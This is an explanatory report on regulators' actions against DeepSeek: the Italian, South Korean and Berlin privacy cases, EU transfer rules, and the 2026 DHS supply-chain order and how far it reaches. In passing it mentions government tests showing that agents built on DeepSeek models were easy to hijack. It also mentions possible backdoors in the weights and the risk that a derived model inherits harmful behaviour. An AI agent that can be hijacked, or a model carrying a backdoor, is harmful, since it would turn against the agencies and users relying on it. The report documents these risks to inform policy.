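Italians could apparently still use the website at the end of 2025. On 10 December, officials from another Italian regulator, the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law, recorded the chatbot's answers to questions they asked in Italian. The AGCM (2025) also found that the website had been available in Italy since November 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek told the Garante that it had not entered the market.

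It is unclear whether the Garante had allowed this. ECC-Net Italia, the Italian branch of a European network of consumer advice centres, reports in *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* that the service returned only after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection. The AGCM's decision doesn't fit that account well, because it describes the app's removal as DeepSeek's own choice and doesn't mention that the website was interrupted or that the app returned. Either the Garante relaxed its order with little publicity or DeepSeek kept serving Italians despite it, and the position in December 2026 is no clearer.

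The AGCM's own case was about hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. DeepSeek warned users only in English that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only", and the AGCM thought the warning might not be enough. It tried to notify the company in April 2025 and got no answer, so it published the notice in its bulletin in June.

This time DeepSeek cooperated. It hired Italian lawyers, attended a hearing in September and offered changes, which DeepSeek (2025) described as proof of its keen interest in working with the regulator. It promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page, and a third on medical, legal and financial answers. It also promised to translate its terms of use, train its staff in Italian consumer law and try to reduce hallucinations. According to the AGCM, the Italian version would be the first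 that DeepSeek had adapted for a single country.

The AGCM made these promises binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding a breach. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported the decision when it became public on 5 January. Breaking the promises could cost DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million. The warnings were in place by April 2026, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The regulator had obtained similar promises from the French company Mistral and from Nova AI, a service offering several chatbots, so this case had little to do with DeepSeek being Chinese.

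The Garante had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data. Eleven months later another Italian regulator, the AGCM, accepted a registration page in Italian where new users would enter that data. The two regulators were applying different laws, and the AGCM had no power to lift the Garante's order. But DeepSeek could hardly have kept its promises to the AGCM while fully obeying the Garante.

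### South Korea's investigation

In South Korea, DeepSeek accepted early on that local law applied. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, announced an investigation on 7 February 2025. New downloads stopped on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily. Some accounts say the commission suspended them, but a commission official said DeepSeek did so voluntarily, after acknowledging that it had paid too little attention to Korean data protection law. The suspension did not affect copies already installed.

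The commission approved its findings on 23 April and published them the next day. ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* quotes the official Nam Seok as saying that DeepSeek at first sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports four recipients. One was in the United States and the other three were in China, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*.

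The most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent the text users typed, along with technical data, to Volcano Engine, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud service. NowSecure's test of the iPhone app had also found data going there, but only technical data.

DeepSeek admitted the transfers but said that it used Volcano Engine to fix security weaknesses and improve the service, that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance, and that nobody would use the data for marketing. The commission replied that sending the text users typed was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The investigators also found that users could not refuse to have their text used to train DeepSeek's models.

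The commission then asked DeepSeek to delete the text it had sent to Volcano Engine. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* adds that the company had to publish a privacy policy in Korean, appoint a representative in the country and undergo follow-up audits. The IAPP calls this a "corrective order", whereas MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025), a summary of the official statement, uses "corrective recommendations". Under Korean privacy law, a company that accepts a recommendation has the same duties as if it had received an order.

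The app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April 2025, about ten weeks after DeepSeek had withdrawn it. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. That same day, the commission presented its handling of DeepSeek in a competition for good examples of public administration.

The commission objected that users had not known about or agreed to the transfer of their data to China, which DeepSeek could address with a clearer policy and proper consent. None of the reported changes required it to keep Koreans' data out of China. They did little to address the fear that Chinese intelligence might obtain the data, so they gave South Korean ministries no reason to lift their own blocks.

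### The European rule on transfers

European law is harder to satisfy because it also takes account of the country where the data ends up. Under the GDPR, a regulator examining a transfer to a "third country", meaning one outside the EU and a few closely associated states, works through several questions:

1. Does the GDPR apply to the company? It does if the company offers a service to people in the EU, wherever its own offices are.
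2. Does the company pass personal data to somebody in a third country?
3. Has the European Commission issued an adequacy decision, a formal ruling that the country protects data about as well as the EU does? Japan and South Korea have one, but China does not.
4. If there is no such decision, has the company provided "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46? The usual safeguard is a standard contract in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. Users must also have rights that they can enforce and effective ways to seek redress.
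5. If there are no safeguards either, does a narrow exception apply, such as explicit consent from a person who knows the risks? Regulators don't accept these exceptions as a basis for sending every user's data abroad as a matter of routine.

The fourth question is the main obstacle for DeepSeek. A contract binds the companies that sign it, but not the Chinese security services. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company relying on such a contract must check whether the destination country's law would prevent the recipient from keeping it. DeepSeek would probably have to store Europeans' data outside China and make sure nobody in China could reach it, because rewriting its privacy policy cannot solve that problem.

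### Berlin's report to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, applied this rule in 2025. The first question was easier than it had been in Italy, because DeepSeek listed its app in German app stores, described it in German and let people use it in German. Kamp found on the fourth question that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that Germans' data had equivalent protection in China. Chinese authorities had extensive rights of access, and users had no effective legal remedy there.

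On 6 May Kamp gave DeepSeek the choice of stopping the transfers, making them lawful or withdrawing the app from German stores. The company did none of these. Kamp could have fined it but decided not to because Berlin could not have collected the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

Instead Kamp turned to the companies that distributed the app. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must then consider the report and decide what to do. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after consulting the authorities of three other German states. Heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that a block would have been new, since breaches of the GDPR normally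 lead to fines.

JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) overstates the step. Kamp is the commissioner of one German state, and a report under the DSA is a request that the platform may refuse.

Google and Apple both refused to remove the app. It was still in both stores on 11 August, according to Euractiv's *Google keeps DeepSeek on German app store, spiting data protectors* (2025). By then, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not replied, as Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reported. Apple refused later in the year, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*.

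The commissioner planned to challenge the refusals through the complaints procedure that the DSA requires platforms to run. The office could then go to an independent dispute body, which cannot impose a binding settlement. Berlin is not known to have announced an outcome by December 2026.

#### Was Berlin's legal argument sound?

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Kamp chose the wrong rule and the wrong procedure. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not "transferring" it, because a transfer needs one organisation that sends the data and another that receives it. On this view, a Berliner who types a question into DeepSeek gives data directly to a Chinese company, so the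 answer to the second question in the list above is no.

Kamp's Berlin office partly answered this objection by writing that DeepSeek passes users' data to Chinese processors, other companies that handle it on DeepSeek's behalf. That looks much more like a transfer, and the Korean findings about Volcano Engine make the claim plausible. But the argument covers only the data DeepSeek shares, and the company could weaken it by keeping everything on its own servers. DeepSeek's February 2026 privacy policy says it collects data "directly" in China, which is the wording one would expect from a company relying on Christakis's reading. The Garante avoided the difficulty by treating storage in China as a security failure.

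Christakis's second objection is that a report under the DSA leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute. An app might then be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another, without any court having ruled on it. Christakis would have regulators use the GDPR's ordinary powers against companies that cooperate or have a European office and, as a last resort against the others, issue a formal order under a different article of the DSA. The order would bind the platform, which could appeal it. The second objection is more convincing than the first, because a binding order would have forced a decision on whether the app was lawful, whereas Berlin's report let Apple and Google leave it in their stores.

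### How the outcomes compare

| Authority | What it wanted | What happened to the app | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy | An end to processing of data from people in Italy | DeepSeek withdrew it from Italian stores before the order, but the website stayed open | Unclear |
| AGCM, Italy | Clearer warnings about false answers | No removal sought | Closed, with binding promises |
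| PIPC, South Korea | Consent, disclosure and deletion of data | DeepSeek suspended new downloads for about ten weeks | Closed in November 2025 |
| Berlin commissioner | Lawful transfers or withdrawal of the app | Apple and Google kept it in their stores | No known result |

In each country, the app disappeared from the stores only if DeepSeek withdrew it. The company did so in Italy and South Korea but refused in Germany, where the app stayed available. Privacy regulators therefore had less practical power over the app than their public statements suggested. The 2024 US law against TikTok was much stronger in this respect because it bound the app stores themselves.

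DeepSeek's willingness to cooperate seems to have depended partly on how much regulators asked of it. The Korean commission and the AGCM asked for deletions, translations and warnings, which were easy to provide. Berlin's demand would have meant moving data out of China or giving up the German app stores. Experience may also have made DeepSeek more cooperative. In January it dismissed the Garante's questions within a day, but by September it was sending lawyers to a hearing in Italy.

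### What the measures could not do about downloaded weights

The Garante limited its order to processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The Korean and German cases also concerned data that users sent to the company. None of these measures applies to a Milan hospital that runs R1 on its own computers. The hospital is responsible for its patients' data under the GDPR, as it would be with an American model.

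Personal data inside the model is a harder problem. A model trained on someone's personal information may later repeat it. The Berlin office warned in its annual report that deleting such information may be impossible without deleting or retraining the whole model and, after publication, every copy. In Korea, for example, users could not at first stop DeepSeek from training on what they typed. If any of that text went into a model the company published, deleting the stored messages would not remove it from copies people had already downloaded. No regulator has reported finding Korean users' text in the weights.

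The Garante asked about training data in its first letter but did not rule on the issue in its order two days later. Even a finding that DeepSeek had trained R1 unlawfully would have been hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous people with copies of the model on their own machines.

Only one of DeepSeek's promises to regulators, its commitment to the AGCM to reduce hallucinations through better training, could affect people who run the weights themselves. They would have to download a newer model to benefit. The Italian warnings are part of DeepSeek's own website and app, so a company that builds a chatbot on the weights has to write its own. Some companies may not realise this, since *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators were still worried in October 2026 that businesses might unknowingly rely on Chinese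 AI inside "open-source" software.

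## What did the 2026 DHS order cover that earlier rules had not?

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave federal civilian agencies their first common rule on DeepSeek. These agencies' own rules had mostly covered the app on employees' phones and computers. The DHS order also told agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove software that other companies had built with its models. DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which deals with what agencies buy and install, so the order applies more clearly to a vendor's product than to a free website that agencies neither buy nor install.

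### How FASCSA works

In September 2017, DHS told civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and DHS feared that the Russian government could exploit that access. Agencies had 30 days to find the software and 90 days to start removing it. The directive covered Kaspersky's own products but not Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The 2026 order also covered DeepSeek when it was built into other companies' products.

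Mondaq explained that FASCSA grew out of that directive. The act became law on 21 December 2018 and gave the government a standing procedure it can use against any supplier.

The procedure begins when someone refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), the interagency body that the Act created. The referral can come from inside or outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The council's members come from DHS, the departments of Justice, Defense and Commerce, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government's main purchasing agency, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to the council's rules on the government's publishing website, GovInfo. Under the Act, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 41—Public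 Contracts*, OMB's director chooses the senior OMB official who chairs the council.

The council reviews public and non-public information about the supplier. If it recommends an order, it must notify the supplier, which then has 30 days to argue against the recommendation. The council may also describe changes that could lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but it only has to do so "where practicable", and that decision is in its "sole and unreviewable discretion", according to Pocket Law's *Section 1323 Functions and authorities*. The notice stays confidential until an official has issued an order and told the supplier. Outsiders may therefore never learn that the council investigated a company if no order followed.

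According to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §1323*, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence must decide on any ban, and can delegate that decision only to very senior officials. The council cannot impose a ban itself. Under the US Code on GovInfo, agencies "shall comply" with an order. The official who issues it must also inform Congress and give the supplier the information behind it, as far as national security and law enforcement allow.

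PolicyRisk notes that the Act does not let an official ban a supplier just because it is foreign-owned. DHS therefore needed more than DeepSeek's Chinese ownership to exclude it.

A supplier can challenge an order only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and only within 60 days of being notified, according to Inside Global Tech's *Jumping to Exclusions* (2019). That court read the Act broadly when it backed the Defense Department's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. DeepSeek would probably find it hard to win there.

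FASCSA gives companies more protection than a separate law that only the military can use. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* explains that under the military law, officials need not notify the company or let it respond, and the company cannot go to court.

### The first order, against Acronis

The government issued its first FASCSA order in 2025, more than six years after the Act became law. The Director of National Intelligence ordered intelligence agencies to stop buying from Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, and to remove its products. The order took effect on 11 July, has no end date, and appeared on SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

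The order against Acronis covered the intelligence agencies and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence with especially tight limits on access. The Agriculture Department could still buy Acronis software for its ordinary computers. The public learned little about the reasons for the order. The SAM.gov entry, quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, refers to information the government had given Acronis in its notice. DHS, by contrast, published several pieces of its case against DeepSeek, so outsiders can judge the argument.

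The Acronis order also showed how a FASCSA order affects contractors. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders* (2023) amended the government's purchasing rules to carry such orders into contracts. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the resulting clause bars a contractor from supplying a banned product to the government or using it in performing the contract, and requires the contractor to keep checking SAM.gov. Under the regulations on FindLaw, a removal order can also apply to a computer system that a contractor runs for an agency, and to some of the contractor's other equipment.

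The clause leaves the meaning of "use" open. National Law Review warned that contractors would have to guess at it until the government gave further explanation. Deciding what counts as use is harder for AI than for Acronis's software. A contractor's lawyer might, for example, paste a paragraph of a federal contract into a translation tool without knowing that the tool runs on R1.

### What is known about the road to the order

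According to Bot Mutiny, DHS said it acted after reviewing the FASC's recommendation and "affiliated evidence". The government has not said who referred DeepSeek to the council, when the review began or when the council made its recommendation. It is also not publicly known whether DeepSeek used its 30 days to respond.

Senator Tom Cotton wrote to OMB in February 2025 asking for a wider rule. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration was considering banning DeepSeek from government devices. No published document connects the letter or those discussions with the council's recommendation, although an OMB official chairs the council.

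By mid-June 2026, about five weeks before the date on the order, the administration had not imposed trade restrictions on DeepSeek. According to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a news item reposted on a blog, the administration had declined to put the company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed foreign companies. A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but would not have stopped civil servants from opening its website.

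### What DHS ordered

The cover of order 2026-01 gives 24 July 2026 as the original release date. DHS filed the order for publication on 19 October, and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day, according to EconoTimes. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, drew attention to the late disclosure. The notice became public on the day of filing, so outsiders waited 87 days to read the order, compared with 69 for the Acronis order.

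Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave civilian agencies two main instructions, which Bot Mutiny quotes at length. They had to immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, which included taking them off approved product lists and online marketplaces. They also had to immediately remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

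Accounts differ slightly on whether the order bans buying other companies' products. Bot Mutiny mentions these products only when describing what must be removed, whereas the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg also describes a ban on buying them. The difference hardly matters in practice, because an agency that bought such a product would have to remove it at once.

"Immediately" is stricter than the 30 days agencies had to remove TikTok, but it was probably unrealistic for software built into other products. DHS expected some delay. It encouraged agencies to take precautions until they had finished the mandatory removal, such as monitoring their internet traffic, limiting the data that could leave their systems and flagging unusual activity.

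An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception in writing. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or the national interest, and describe any other way of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides these requests.

Bot Mutiny points out that DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. BNN Bloomberg describes the document as a July memo to agencies, so they could still have met the deadline. But a software vendor that first heard of the ban in October would have been too late to ask a customer to seek an exception.

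The order also affects contractors, though accounts differ on how. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the ban applies to prime contractors and subcontractors. The instructions that Bot Mutiny quotes are addressed to agencies, but the standard purchasing clause can extend an order to their suppliers. Under that clause, an engineering company could not use R1 to design a bridge for the Transportation Department, but could use it for a private client.

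#### Systems that the order leaves out

The order does not apply to national security systems, even when a civilian agency owns them. The Act does not give DHS authority over those systems, which are the responsibility of the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 fills only part of this gap. Section 1532 covers the Defense Department, and section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems. A classified computer in a part of the Treasury that does no intelligence work appears to fall outside both sections and the DHS order, and no other published rule that names DeepSeek seems to forbid it there. DeepSeek is unlikely to be on such a computer, however, because classified systems normally need security approval and have no connection to the public internet.

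### The reasons DHS gave

DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", ABC News reported. Most of the department's reasons were about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government's cyber and intelligence services have wide authority to enter private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when someone opens an account, and may identify the person's device. Officials or vendors might also type sensitive information into DeepSeek. DHS warned that this information, combined with public data, could give China useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes.

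DHS also cited research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app. Bot Mutiny lists three of the order's sources: DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House select committee's report and NowSecure's test of the app. All three had been public for more than a year. The list does not include the federal government's own tests, which had found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack.

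These reasons support a ban on the app and website much better than a ban on everything built with DeepSeek's models. DHS evidently understood the difference, because the passage Woollacott quotes about personal information refers only to "DeepSeek-hosted instances". For R1 running on an American server, the main reason that still applies is DHS's warning that the models "may" contain malware or other weaknesses. No published study has found a deliberate backdoor in them, so the broadest part of the order has the least evidence behind it. DHS could have made a stronger case with the hijacking tests, which the government had run on the weights themselves.

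### One analyst, five ways to reach DeepSeek

The table shows how five rules would apply to an analyst who wants to use DeepSeek on an office phone or computer to summarise a long report. It assumes that each rule covers the analyst's organisation and that the analyst has no exception or waiver. H.R. 1121, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, never became law, so its column shows what the bill would have done.

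| Route | NASA memo | H.R. 1121 | Section 1532 | Australia's direction | DHS order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Website | Barred | Probably barred | Barred | Barred | Probably barred |
| Weights on a US cloud | Unclear | Unclear | Barred | Unclear | Barred |
| Weights on a local machine | Unclear | Unclear | Barred | Unclear | Probably barred |
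| Vendor's product | Barred if it sends NASA's data to DeepSeek, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Barred if it runs DeepSeek's AI | Barred if it opens DeepSeek's web service, otherwise unclear | Barred |

All five rules cover the phone app, and their coverage of the website is almost as clear. H.R. 1121 would have left the details to OMB. OMB had blocked internet traffic to TikTok under a very similar law, so it would probably have blocked DeepSeek's website too.

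The DHS order addresses DeepSeek's website only indirectly. An analyst who opens the site in a browser hasn't bought anything and has no DeepSeek software to remove. DHS clearly wanted to stop this kind of use, since it warned about what government employees might type into DeepSeek's applications. An agency could reasonably block the website as a DeepSeek service. But NASA and Australia were more direct, forbidding staff to use or open DeepSeek's services.

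The rules differ most in how they treat downloaded weights. NASA and Australia both barred DeepSeek's "products", which may or may not include weights that anyone can download for free. The term "DeepSeek application" in H.R. 1121 is just as unclear. Section 1532 avoids the problem by covering any AI that DeepSeek developed.

The DHS order clearly covers a cloud company that offers R1 to its customers, because the company is selling a third-party service built on DeepSeek's model. Whether it covers an analyst who downloads R1 to a laptop is a little less clear, because no third party is involved and the order applies only if the weights themselves are a DeepSeek "product". They probably are, given DHS's warning about the models.

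The DHS order added most to the earlier civilian rules by covering vendors' products that use DeepSeek models. If the analyst's office bought a search tool from an American company, and the tool summarised documents using R1 on the company's own servers, the order would require the office to remove it. NASA's memo doesn't clearly forbid such a tool, and H.R. 1121 wouldn't have either.

Section 1532 had already covered such a tool at the Pentagon. The DHS order may be wider, because section 1532 depends on who developed the AI, while DHS's wording depends on how the product was made. For example, it is unclear whether section 1532 covers Perplexity's R1 1776, but the DHS order clearly does, because Perplexity made that model by retraining DeepSeek's R1.

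### What does "developed using DeepSeek implementations" mean?

The published accounts of the order do not define this phrase, and journalists have read it differently. The Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg refers at one point to third-party services "using the Chinese AI model", which suggests that the model must still be part of the service. Woollacott describes the ban as covering "any technology built with the aid of the company's AI models", which would include products that no longer contain any DeepSeek model.

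Some cases are easy under either reading. A chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's paid programming interface is covered, and so is an office assistant that runs a retrained copy of R1. The readings come apart in cases like these:

- A university trains a new model on answers that R1 wrote. The new model has learned from DeepSeek's but contains none of its weights.
- A programmer asks R1 to write part of a payroll program. The finished program contains no AI at all.
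- A company runs an American model with one of the free programs that DeepSeek has published to make AI models run faster. No DeepSeek model is involved, but the program could count as a DeepSeek "implementation".

Taken literally, "developed using" covers the payroll program. DHS probably did not mean to include it, because its reasons were about data sent to China and faults in the models. The payroll program does not send anything to DeepSeek or run its model. R1 could have introduced a security hole into the code, but so could any other model or person, and code review is the usual protection.

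The university's model is harder to judge. If R1 had learned to repeat Chinese propaganda or write insecure code, a model trained on its answers might learn some of the same behavior. It might also learn nothing harmful, particularly if the university used only R1's solutions to mathematics problems. The order's wording does not distinguish between these cases.

### How would an agency find a derived model?

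Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. An agency can search its phones for the DeepSeek app, but a product built on R1 can have any name, and its seller may have bought the AI part from someone else.

DHS's advice to monitor internet traffic helps with only some of these products. Monitoring would reveal an office computer that contacts DeepSeek's servers directly. If the computer contacts a vendor in Virginia instead, the agency can see that connection but not whether the vendor then runs R1 itself, sends the text on to China or uses an American model.

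Technicians who have the model's weights can compare them with those DeepSeek has published. A lightly retrained copy of R1 will still have weights very similar to the original's. This comparison would not identify the university's model if the university trained it from scratch, because the two models would share no weights. Technicians also can't make the comparison when the vendor keeps the model on its own servers. Asking the model its name proves little, because models sometimes give the wrong name and a vendor can instruct its model to give a different one.

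Agencies therefore have to rely mostly on what vendors tell them, and vendors have to rely mostly on their own suppliers. The FASC's regulations define a "source" as a supplier "at any tier", according to the official online code eCFR, which includes a subcontractor several steps removed from the agency. But a small software company may have no record of which model produced the data it used for training.

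This gives vendors a reason not to ask their suppliers about DeepSeek models, because a vendor that checks and admits to using R1 loses the sale, while one that never asks can honestly say that it knows of no DeepSeek model in its product. Agencies could reduce the problem by requiring vendors to name the model behind each AI feature. Tennessee's advisory council proposed a similar requirement in 2025. False answers would then be easier to punish, but agencies would still need a way to detect them.

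### Is so wide a rule justified?

The best argument for the wide rule is that vendors could easily avoid a narrow one. If DHS had banned only products with DeepSeek's name on them, a vendor could have downloaded R1, renamed it and sold it to an agency. The renamed model would have been just as vulnerable to hijacking.

A rule that allowed safe uses would also require checking. The Czech government lets its ministries use DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and cannot contact DeepSeek's servers, which a technician can test on a ministry's own computer. But if a product runs on a vendor's servers, the agency would have to take the vendor's word that no data went to China. A complete ban at least gives the vendor a simple instruction.

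The DHS order probably affects agencies little, since few civilian staff are known to have tried DeepSeek and American companies offer many alternatives. It may affect vendors more, because some chose DeepSeek's models for their low price and would have to rebuild their products. They could replace R1 with Kimi or Qwen, two other Chinese models that the order doesn't cover.

A more serious objection is that the order could block the government's own research. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and tests DeepSeek's models by running their weights. Read literally, the order requires Commerce to remove those weights unless CISA grants an exception. Section 1532's grounds for a waiver include research and testing. DHS instead gave mission-critical functions and the national interest as examples, though testing Chinese models could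 reasonably qualify as both. It is not publicly known whether CAISI asked for an exception. If CAISI has to stop testing the models, the government will lose its best source of evidence on whether the ban is still needed.

On balance, DHS had good reason to include products that contain or rely on a DeepSeek model, because an agency cannot easily tell the safer ones from the others. The case for removing a program only because its developers had some help from R1 is weak. DHS could fix most of this problem by limiting the phrase to products that run a DeepSeek model or send data to one, and by exempting official testing.
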